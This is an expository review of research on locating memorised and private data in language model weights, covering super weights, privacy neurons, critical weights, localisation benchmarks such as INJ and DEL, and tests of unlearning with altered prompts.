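Some models contain a few individual weights, known as super weights, that they need to produce almost any coherent text. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, setting one weight in the second layer's MLP to zero raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 17 to nearly 2,900. The model then repeats itself and can't complete simple sentences, let alone a memorised passage.

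A super weight can easily produce a false positive. If an experimenter deletes one MLP at a time and measures only recall, the MLP with the super weight will seem to store every passage. Gradients and saliency scores calculated on memorised text may point to the same weight, because predicting that text also depends on it. A super weight can also distort random controls, because a random mask that deletes 5% of the weights has a 5% chance of including it, and one such mask can dominate the average perplexity.

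Size alone does not identify these weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the collapse in OLMo, but found that deleting the largest weights did no harm in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The largest weights in the Qwen model were larger (about 1.20) than those in the smaller OLMo model (0.83). The study attributes the effect to unusually large activations, whose pattern differs between model families.

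Measuring the loss on control text after each deletion will reveal a super weight. The experimenter can then restore that weight, delete the rest of the block and test recall again. Small noise is unlikely to cause this problem, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 would typically change a weight of 0.83 by only about 0.6%.

### Choosing between noise and deletion

Unlike noise, deletion always moves weights towards zero, and the experimenter can't choose how far. A compromise is to shrink a block's weights gradually, for example in steps of 10% up to 100%. This shows whether memorised text fails before control text. A single deletion can't show this if it makes both fail.

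How far deletion moves the model depends on which weights it removes. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the smallest 30% account for only about 1.5% of the sum of squared weights. Deleting them moves the model as far as adding noise with a standard deviation 12% as large as that of the weights. Deleting a random 30% moves it about four and a half times as far. Two experiments that both delete 30% of the weights may therefore perturb the model by very different amounts. Even at the same distance, noise and deletion can give different results, as in the example of the two blocks with equal curvature.

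Deleting a head can also fail to reveal its role in memorisation if the head has a backup elsewhere in the model. Adding noise could reveal that role, because the head stays active and its corrupted output may interfere with the backup. Deleting both heads together might also reveal it, but testing every pair is rarely practical, since a model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs. A learned mask can search for combinations, although it may find only one of many that work.

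Surveying blocks takes less compute with deletion than with noise, because deletion gives the same result every time and needs no repeated draws. Deleting 1,024 heads one by one and testing each model on 2,000 texts takes about 2 million forward passes, compared with 41 million for noise with 20 draws per head. Training a mask takes more compute than a simple ranking and requires gradients, but it can assess all the weights together.

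Deletion is better for testing whether a block is necessary for recall, while noise is better for testing whether memorised text needs more precise weights than control text. A developer who only wants to stop a model from reciting known passages may do better with a learned mask or a directed edit, neither of which requires finding where the passages are stored.

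## Locating private data and membership leakage

Most of the experiments so far used passages dozens of tokens long, many with several copies in the training data. Private details are usually shorter and rarer. A telephone number might take up six tokens in one email and occur nowhere else, and averaging the loss over the whole text can hide a change in the loss on the number. If a weight perturbation raises the loss on those six tokens by 3 each, each becomes about 20 times less probable, but the average loss over a 500-token email rises by only 0.036.

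A model can also leak private information without reproducing it. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, evidence that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that the weights involved in this kind of leak may differ from those involved in extraction.

### Secrets in otherwise predictable text

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured leakage on the private tokens alone. They split a fine-tuning dataset in half at random and trained one model on each half with the same settings. For a token $x_t$ in the first model's half, they define the target reference advantage as

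$$\mathrm{TRA}_t(x) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the first model's probability and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the second's. Both models can learn how people write telephone numbers, so that knowledge cancels out, but only the first has seen this particular number. If it gives the next digit a probability of 0.9 and the second model gives it 0.1, the advantage is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

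Developers often stop fine-tuning when the loss on held-out text stops falling, which limits memorisation in general but is least effective for rare secrets. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed this with 2,000 synthetic files on job applicants. Most of the examples asked the model to copy contact details from the file. A few asked for the applicant's favourite number, which appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could only memorise it. When 20 of the 2,000 examples asked for the number, small Pythia models memorised the numbers far more strongly than when they trained on those 20 examples alone. The 20 examples alone contained no general pattern to learn, and the held-out loss was lowest after a single pass. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept the held-out loss falling for several more passes, during which the model could keep memorising the numbers. A telephone number in an otherwise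 predictable email is a similar case.

TRAP, their remedy, adds $w \max(0, \mathrm{TRA}_t - \epsilon)$ to the loss on every token, so nobody has to label the private ones. With $w = 1$, the penalty's gradient cancels that of the ordinary loss once the advantage exceeds $\epsilon$, and training no longer pushes that token's probability up. On the mixture, TRAP brought leakage of the 20 numbers close to the level of an untrained model and raised held-out loss by a few thousandths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that 20 numbers are too few to rank the best defences, and that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the penalty.

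TRAP works on token probabilities and doesn't locate anything in the weights. For a localisation study, its advantage measure is mainly useful for choosing test material. Tokens with a high advantage are good candidates for memorised text, and tokens of the same kind with an advantage near zero could serve as controls. The advantage adds nothing as a measure of sensitivity, because perturbing the first model leaves the second unchanged, so the advantage changes by the same amount as the first model's log probability.

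### When the prompt gives the answer away

A model that completes an email address correctly may have worked it out from the owner's name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the apparent leakage of PII has this explanation. They collected names, email addresses and telephone numbers in 32 languages from the public training corpus of the mGPT models, which have 560 million to 13 billion parameters. For each secret $s$ and prompt $p$, they calculated

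$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|},$$

where $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest string of characters that the two have in common. If the prompt contains the name Maria Jensen and the address is mariajensen@gmail.com, the overlap is 11 of 21 characters, or 0.52, ignoring spaces and capitals. Luo and colleagues used versions of this score adapted to email addresses and telephone numbers.

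Given the 100 tokens that preceded each secret in the corpus, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 telephone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others, and it reproduced almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

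Given only the owner's name and a short template, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in the usual way. Only three were also among the addresses it had reproduced from the original context.

High overlap doesn't rule out memorisation, since a prompt can contain a strong cue for an address the model has also memorised. The comparison with unseen data is more convincing. Luo and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer rose with overlap in much the same way for training-set and test-set secrets, and that the models completed some unseen secrets when the cues were strong.

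They also asked for lists of email addresses and telephone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real telephone numbers, less than 0.3% of the candidates it generated. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible. Some of the matches may be coincidences or widely published business numbers, but they can't have come from cues in the prompts, which contained no digits to copy.

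The eight membership attacks did little better than guessing. Each attack's score is the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, and most scores were between 0.50 and 0.60. Random guessing would also score slightly above 0.5 on average. There were about 980 samples per language, and if half were members, guessing would average about 0.515. The average for English was 0.525.

These results concern pre-training only. Models can memorise secrets during fine-tuning, as the favourite numbers and the planted canaries in the rounding experiments show. But the results make it harder to locate private data in the weights, because if a model builds an address from a name, deleting neurons until the address disappears may only remove its ability to join a first name to a surname. Luo and colleagues criticise two earlier methods of editing private data out of models for treating every leaked detail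 as memorised.

### Privacy neurons

*Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports early evidence that a model's memorisation of personally identifiable information (PII) depends on a small share of its neurons. The researchers studied GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using text from Enron emails and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They counted the outputs of attention's query, key and value matrices as neurons, along with ordinary MLP neurons.

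Each neuron gets a switch $m_i$ that multiplies its output, while the model's own weights stay fixed. During training, the switch is partly random:

$$m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s_i(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, whose distribution depends on a trainable parameter $\alpha_i$. The constant $\gamma$ is slightly below 0 and $\zeta$ is slightly above 1, so the formula often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, for instance, any $s_i$ below 1/12 switches the neuron off. The formula is smooth between 0 and 1, so gradients can still adjust $\alpha_i$.

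Training alternates between lowering the log probability of the private tokens and lowering the ordinary loss on the text. Both objectives include a penalty, multiplied by $\eta$, on the number of neurons switched off, so a higher $\eta$ gives a smaller mask.

The neurons in the masks were spread almost evenly over the layers, apart from a dip in layer 3, and their share was much higher in MLPs than in attention. The table shows the percentage of tokens the models predicted correctly before and after Chen and colleagues switched these neurons off.

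| Model | Text | Private tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Court judgments | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Court judgments | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| 125 million | Enron emails | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| 1.3 billion | Enron emails | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

The effect was clearly stronger on private tokens, but the damage to other text was not trivial, especially for the smaller model on court judgments. On those judgments, eliminating nearly all recall of PII required masking about 3.5% of the neurons, while accuracy on other text began to fall at around 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the neurons are also used for other knowledge, and they chose a smaller mask as a compromise.

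Masks trained on different examples of the same category of PII overlapped heavily. Masks for different categories overlapped less, and masks for random text were even more distinct. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are specific to kinds of PII. However, if two masks trained on different sets of dates contain mostly the same neurons, those neurons can't be storing one particular date. The model may need them to write any date. The sample outputs suggest something similar for names. After deactivation, one model copied a name from earlier in the prompt, and another wrote "the" where a person's initials should have been.

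The "other tokens" in the table are mostly ordinary words, so a better control would be names and dates of the same kind that the model had never seen. The choice of PII is also questionable. The categories for court judgments include laws and dates, which are often not private. The Enron prompts for an address include the owner's name, so a model can guess the address from the name.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) extends the idea to several languages. The method uses gradients to select neurons that score highly across many private samples. It classes neurons selected in every language as universal and the rest as language-specific. The same objection applies, since a neuron that helps to write digits would probably score highly in every language, whether or not it stores anyone's telephone number.

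### Layers that change most during fine-tuning

In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's weights before and after it trains on private text, instead of deleting neurons. They use this comparison to identify weights that they describe as responsible for memorising sensitive data.

They fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 on ordinary English sentences and, separately, on sensitive text such as telephone numbers, login details, credit card numbers and medical prescriptions. They measured how much the weights of the MLP and the attention in each layer changed, $\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\rVert$. Ordinary text changed all the layers by similar amounts. Sensitive text changed the MLPs in the last few layers much more than the rest of the model. Rashid and colleagues report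 the same kind of imbalance in BERT, Gemma and Llama-2.

They attribute the imbalance to unfamiliar text and expect it for any data that differs enough from the pre-training data. Credit card numbers and passwords are full of digits and odd strings. To predict them, a model has to change its next-token predictions, which late MLPs directly affect. The large changes could therefore reflect learning the format of a credit card number more than memorising any particular one. To separate the two, an experimenter could fine-tune a second model on credit card numbers that are new at every step. This model could learn the format but would have little chance to memorise a number, so any extra change in the first model would be better evidence that it had stored particular numbers.

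Even then, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, which also depends on the curvature in that direction. For example, the large changes in Pythia's embeddings seemed to be only a by-product of training.

Resetting the late MLPs to their values before fine-tuning would show whether recall of the secrets depends on the changes to those layers. Putting only the changed late MLPs into the original model would show whether those changes are sufficient for recall. Chen and colleagues' nearly even distribution of neurons over the layers is compatible with Rashid and colleagues' result, because a layer can be necessary for recall without changing much during fine-tuning.

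### Signals in the whole weight matrix

Membership leakage may also leave a trace in the overall structure of the weights. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) looked for a trace that an auditor could measure without any data. They trained 44 networks on photographs and 44 on a table of numerical data, varying the depth, width and training settings. They then attacked each network with LiRA, a strong membership attack that uses reference models.

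The best predictor of LiRA's AUC was the stable rank of the weight matrices,

$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2},$$

which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of $8/4 = 2$, while five equal values would give 5. A high stable rank therefore means that a matrix acts with similar strength in many directions. Its rank correlation with the attack's AUC was 0.87 on the photographs and 0.60 on the table, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the gap between training and test performance.

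Unlike the noise scores discussed earlier, the measure has the advantage of staying the same when a whole matrix is multiplied by 10. But the correlation may have little to do with memorisation itself. Wider matrices tend to have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly reflects the network's capacity. It also failed to predict the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a correlation of 0.02 on the photographs and −0.44 on the table.

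Another measure, the log alpha-norm, combines the shape of the distribution of singular values with their scale. It correlated with this true-positive rate at −0.55 and −0.41, but even combined with the performance gap, it explained less than a fifth of the variation. Preen and Smith do not claim a causal link, and they did not test transformers or text. Their measures may help to identify a model that leaks, but because they average over layers, they can't show which part of the model is responsible.

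*Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim et al., 2026) finds that models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where the loss is flat, can leak more membership information than models trained without it. The paper links the extra leakage to more uniform confidence on unseen examples, which makes training examples easier to tell apart from them. Low average sensitivity to weight noise, which MoPe-style measurements would detect, is therefore not evidence that a model protects its training data.

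### Critical weights

Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, scored individual weights for membership leakage. They tested two types of image classifier, a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer (ViT). The main experiments did not include a large language model, although AlphaGalileo's press release on the work, *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, mentions such models as an example of networks made of weights.

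To score the weights, Fang and Kim took a copy of a trained classifier and exaggerated the difference between its behaviour on members and non-members. For 30 steps, they trained the copy to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{members}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{non-members}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on training images. The second is the distance between the copy's predictions on unseen images and those of an untrained network. The copy therefore still does well on its training images but does poorly on new ones. At each step, weight $i$'s privacy score increases by $\lvert g_i w_i\rvert$, the absolute value of the gradient times the weight. A second score, for learnability, uses the same product but takes the gradient from the ordinary training loss.

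Only a small share of the weights had a high score of either kind. The two scores were strongly correlated, at 0.83 over all the weights of ResNet18 and 0.77 for ViT. Among the weights in ViT's attention and MLP layers, the correlation was 0.91. Fang and Kim conclude that most of the weights behind privacy leakage are also critical to performance.

Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are built. Both contain the factor $\lvert w_i\rvert$, so a weight near zero will usually score low on both. The privacy objective also includes the ordinary loss on training images. One could estimate how much of the correlation these overlaps explain by correlating the learnability score with a score from an unrelated objective, such as random labels.

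Fang and Kim then reset the weights with the highest privacy scores to their values before training, froze them, and fine-tuned the others with a method designed to reduce membership leakage. The table gives some results for two such methods, RelaxLoss and CCL, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. RMIA is another attack that uses reference models.

| Model | Training | Test accuracy | LiRA AUC | RMIA AUC |
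|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 79.4% | 0.850 | 0.748 |
| ResNet18 | RelaxLoss | 77.1% | 0.705 | 0.666 |
| ResNet18 | RelaxLoss with rewinding | 76.9% | 0.683 | 0.682 |
| ResNet18 | CCL | 79.6% | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| ResNet18 | CCL with rewinding | 77.8% | 0.648 | 0.743 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 56.5% | 0.829 | 0.844 |
| ViT | RelaxLoss | 57.2% | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| ViT | RelaxLoss with rewinding | 56.8% | 0.559 | 0.633 |

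Rewinding usually reduced leakage, sometimes by a lot and with little loss of accuracy. It did not always help, for example in the RMIA results for ResNet18 with RelaxLoss. Fang and Kim chose the share of weights to rewind, between 1% and 10%, by trying different values in each experiment.

This defence looks promising, but it is weak evidence that the leak was in the weights Fang and Kim rewound. When they rewound and froze only the top 0.1% of weights by privacy score, the loss after fine-tuning was 0.15 on training images and 0.77 on test images, a gap of 0.62. The frozen weights had their original random values, so the other 99.9% must have learned whatever produced this gap. When they rewound 5%, the losses were 0.48 and 0.83, a gap of 0.35. Rewinding and freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of this improvement depends on the privacy score.

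Deleting the high-scoring weights instead of rewinding them reduced accuracy, and fine-tuning could not restore it. Fang and Kim infer that a weight's position matters more than its value. The network evidently needs connections in those positions, but not the specific values they acquired in training.

### Separable or entangled

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues present privacy neurons as a small set that a developer can switch off with limited damage. In the press release on critical weights, Fang says it is "extremely difficult to reduce vulnerability risk without also hurting performance". The studies examined different kinds of leak in different kinds of model, so both could be right.

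Chen and colleagues also searched differently from Fang and Kim. They trained their mask to preserve performance on other text, so that it would avoid neurons that also matter for that performance if it could find others. Fang and Kim ranked weights by their effect on the difference between members and non-members, without trying to preserve performance. Trying to preserve it can make a large difference, as Sakarvadia and colleagues' pruning experiments showed when they compared Subnet with BalancedSubnet. The weights with the highest privacy scores can therefore also matter for performance, even if a more selective set exists.

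Fang and Kim's work supports both positions. A month before their paper on critical weights, they argued in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks* (2026) that privacy risk and generalisation are separable by layer in image classifiers. They trained one network on a full set of images and another on half of it, then measured the distance between the two networks' internal representations of each image. If a layer treats members and non-members alike, this distance should be the same for images used to train both networks and images used to train only one. In ResNets, the distances for the two groups matched through the first three of the four stages and differed only in the last.

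Fang and Kim also trained a simple classifier on each stage's output. The classifiers' accuracy on new images rose steadily through the early stages, then levelled off at about the point where the difference between members and non-members appeared. They conclude that the late layers learn features that fit the training images without helping much on new ones. However, a difference that first becomes visible in the last stage may have been present earlier but much smaller.

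The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rewinding a trained network's critical weights usually reduced it to guessing, so its performance did depend on them, but it recovered once the other weights had trained further. Similarly, the simple classifier worked well on the third stage's output because it had trained on that output, whereas the original network would fail without its last stage. Privacy leakage and performance can therefore depend on the same weights in a network as it stands, even though further training could separate them. Chen and colleagues did no further training after switching neurons off, so some of the damage to other text might also have been repairable.

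Whether language models behave the same way is still an open question. The pairs of models in the TRAP experiments would be well suited to testing this, because the two models in each pair share a training recipe and differ mainly in which secrets they saw. An experimenter could start both models from the same weights, exchange one block at a time between them, and check whether recall of each half's secrets and membership signals for its records move with the block. If both moved with the block while performance on new text stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence for a separable store of private data than a mask or a score from a single model.

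## Tests of whether localisation methods find the right weights

Localisation methods use a mask or a score to select weights, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights they should select. Pre-training changes all the weights together and leaves no record of which changes enabled the model to recite a passage. Researchers often check a localisation by editing the selected weights and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this check is incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show that editing works better where the localisation is stronger, that editing other weights would have failed, or that the selected weights are the best ones to edit.

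A stricter test needs either a memory that the experimenter placed in chosen weights or a prediction that could be wrong. For example, if a passage is stored in certain weights, a localisation method should find those same weights with different prompts that elicit the passage.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks. The first, INJ, tests whether a method can find neurons that were trained to store a known sentence. Its 156 sentences define things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the loss on the sentence fell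 below 0.05 (a perplexity of about 1.05). The localisation method then selects a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its hit rate is the share of the trained neurons that it selected.

They tested five methods. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records the rise in loss on the memorised text. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's response by the length of its output vector. Integrated gradients scales a layer's activations $h$ from zero up to their actual values and adds up each neuron's effect on the probability $P$ of the correct token along the way:

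$$h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The other two methods come from pruning. Slimming gives each neuron a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$L_{\text{memorised}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

so the neurons whose multipliers stay high are those that the model most needs to recite the text. Hard Concrete has the same aim but uses the partly random switches that Chen and colleagues later applied to privacy neurons.

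The table shows the hit rates when Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected 0.1% of them. The last column shows the time needed for one memorised passage on the largest model.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 1 minute |
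| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 12 seconds |
| Zero-Out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | – | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% | 43 minutes |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% | 0.3 seconds |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |

All five methods did far better than chance. Each method flagged as many neurons as the experimenters had chosen, so the hit rate is also the share of flagged neurons that were correct. On the largest model, about half the neurons that even the best methods flagged were wrong. Letting Hard Concrete flag five times as many neurons on that model raised its hit rate to 82.3%, but about five in six of the neurons it flagged were then wrong.

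Chang and colleagues attribute the success of the two pruning methods to their assessing many neurons together. Zero-Out, which deletes neurons one at a time, is the most direct test of each neuron and by far the slowest, yet it did poorly on the larger models. The effects of deleting neurons individually do not reliably predict the effect of deleting them together, because the effects interact. Off-diagonal entries of the Hessian matter in pruning for the same reason.

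### Deleting the neurons that a method names

The second benchmark, DEL, uses passages that models memorised in ordinary pre-training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 for each Pythia model, with prompts of 32 tokens and continuations of 48, and left out highly repetitive text. For GPT-2-XL they found 105 by hand, including poems, speeches, software licences and postal addresses. The localisation method selects neurons for one passage, the experimenters switch them off, and the model predicts each token of the continuation from the true preceding text. With the same neurons off, they also tested the model on the other memorised passages and measured its perplexity on ordinary text from The Pile.

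These are the results of switching off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. Falls in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-2-XL: target passage | GPT-2-XL: other memorised passages | Pythia, 6.9 billion: target passage | Pythia, 6.9 billion: other memorised passages | Pythia: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
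| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The named neurons clearly matter more to the target passage than to the others, but they are not specific to it. The fall of 14.7 points on the other passages means about seven wrong tokens in a 48-token continuation, enough to break exact recall of many of them. Ordinary text suffered less, as perplexity on The Pile rose by 0.52 from 15.24, which adds only about 0.03 to the loss per token. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the neurons may be more specific to memorised text in general than to any one passage.

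In GPT-2-XL, the damage tended to fall on related texts. Switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method failed to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. Another reason to suspect the search is that all five methods scored neurons on the target passage alone, so they could select neurons that other passages also need. BalancedSubnet does use other text in its search, which greatly reduced the collateral damage in the pruning experiments.

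Neither Hard Concrete nor integrated gradients is clearly more specific when the damage to the target is equal. Integrated gradients seems to spare other passages best, but it also removes less of the target. On the larger Pythia model, switching off 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages, about the same as switching off 0.5% with integrated gradients. A similar comparison on the 2.8-billion-parameter model favours integrated gradients.

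Chang and colleagues also tried deleting the same number of neurons from a single layer of GPT-2-XL, about 300 when deleting 0.1% of neurons. This worked less well than spreading the deletions across layers, except in the lowest layer, where deletion harmed recall of every memorised passage. They conclude that the model stores memorised text across many layers. But they searched only MLP neurons, so the benchmark cannot measure what attention contributes.

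The paper reports that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, with Activations last. The INJ scores don't fully support this, because Activations beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models when the planted share was 0.1%. The only solid agreement between the benchmarks is that the two pruning methods score highest.

### Whether planted memories resemble natural ones

A method can do well on INJ and still be poor at finding memories from pre-training. INJ trains a few output vectors to store one sentence while every other weight stays frozen. In pre-training, the model learns a passage along with millions of others, and any weight can change. The passage may also recur after long intervals in which training on other text has partly overwritten the memory of it. Most methods scored higher when Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in fewer neurons, which suggests that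 concentrated memories are easier to find. If natural memories are more diffuse, INJ scores will overstate how well methods find them.

The INJ benchmark also favours methods that select the same share of neurons in every layer, because the experimenters chose neurons at random across all the layers. Hit rates were lower overall when methods had to rank neurons across the whole model. However, INJ may be too harsh, since training may not have used all the chosen neurons, and a method that correctly leaves out an unused one gets a lower score.

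DEL avoids artificial memories, but the neurons that store each memory are not known in advance. It therefore tests whether the neurons a method picks are necessary for recall and specific to that memory, not whether the method found all the neurons involved. A method could miss half of the neurons that store a memory and still score well if deleting the other half stops recall.

### Near-identical models with and without a text

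Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted text under conditions closer to pre-training. They continued training a Pythia checkpoint twice on the same data, but in one run they replaced a few training examples at regular intervals with new sequences. These were 100 sequences of 256 tokens from web pages published after The Pile was collected, and a second set with the same tokens in random order. The model trained on the new sequences is the treatment model, and the other is the control. The experimenters knew what the treatment model had memorised but not which weights stored it, because training could change all of them.

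The results suggest that memorisation draws on general language ability. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of repetitions. Sequences in their natural order were generally easier to memorise than shuffled ones, although the reverse was true for one checkpoint. The control model predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, even though it had not been trained on the text. A method that looks for the weights behind every token of a passage will therefore partly find weights used for ordinary language modelling.

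To look inside the models, Huang and colleagues gave both the same prompt and copied activations from the treatment model into the control, using models with 160 million parameters. For each layer's MLP, they measured how often the control then produced the next memorised token in three conditions. In all three, the information that bypasses the MLP came from the treatment model. The control's MLP either worked on its own input ($p_{\text{none}}$) or received the treatment model's input ($p_{\text{in}}$), or the experimenters replaced its output with the treatment model's ($p_{\text{out}}$). The score is

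$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the three rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, $R$ would be 30/50, or 60%. The control's MLP, which never trained on the text, would supply 60% of what the treatment model's MLP supplies. They did the same for attention.

In most layers $R$ was above 50%, for both attention and MLPs. It was only around 30% in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, and Huang and colleagues think that these parts probably store memorised information. They conclude more generally that verbatim memorisation does not come from specific weights, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A high $R$ in a later layer shows that the layer can process a memorised passage without weights trained on it, if earlier layers supply the right input. The low layers could therefore still hold much of what is specific to the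 passage, with the rest of the model using it to produce the text as it would for any other passage. However, copying one component's activations almost never made the control produce four memorised tokens in a row, so no single component carried a long stretch of text.

In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced the representation of one prompt token, at one layer, with a representation from unrelated text. The model still produced many of the memorised tokens whichever representation was replaced. They infer that the model memorises only some tokens and fills in the others from grammar and context. But if two prompt tokens carry the same cue, replacing only one will have no effect, so redundancy could explain part of this result.

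### Altered prompts after unlearning

If an intervention has removed a passage, the model should fail to recite it from any prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this on three ways of making the smallest GPT-Neo model forget passages: training all the weights to raise the loss on the text (gradient ascent), training only a small selection of weights as Stoehr and colleagues did, and deleting neurons as in DEL.

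They altered each 50-token prompt in two ways. Position changes shortened the prompt or extended it by up to 20 tokens into the memorised continuation. Meaning changes replaced one word with a similar one. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the number of continuation tokens, out of 50, that matched the training text.

| Method of forgetting | Original prompt | Changed position | Changed words |
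|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Selected weights | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Deleted neurons | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

The last two columns record the best result from about a thousand prompts per passage in total, while the first column comes from a single prompt. Some increase was therefore likely even without hidden memory, especially as the longer prompts reveal part of the answer. Running the same search on passages the model had never memorised would show how large this increase is. It is unlikely to explain the main finding, which is that with gradient ascent and selected weights, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%.

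Deleting neurons was more robust to the altered prompts, but the model often repeated itself when given them, so some of its apparent forgetting may be due to general damage. The K-FAC edit showed a milder form of the same weakness when Merullo and colleagues shifted its prompts.

The results with altered prompts show that these methods didn't erase the text, but not that they chose the wrong weights. The methods may have selected only some of the right weights, or the training may have changed the right weights too little.

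### One image, many triggers

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether different triggers for one memory lead to the same weights in Stable Diffusion. This model turns a written prompt into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, which guides the image. Two pruning methods stop the model from copying training images. NeMo removes neurons in the layers through which the embedding influences the image, and an adaptation of Wanda removes individual weights in MLP layers.

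Their test, DoRI, adjusts the embedding directly instead of using ordinary prompts. It runs 50 steps of gradient descent to try to reproduce a particular training image. The table shows the share of memorised images for which at least one of ten attempts produced a close copy.

| Model | Pruning method | Original prompt | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
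| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the optimised embedding itself could be supplying the image by optimising embeddings for images the model had not memorised. Fifty optimisation steps almost never reproduced such an image, and reproducing one reliably took more than 500. The pruned models must therefore have kept much of the information about the memorised images.

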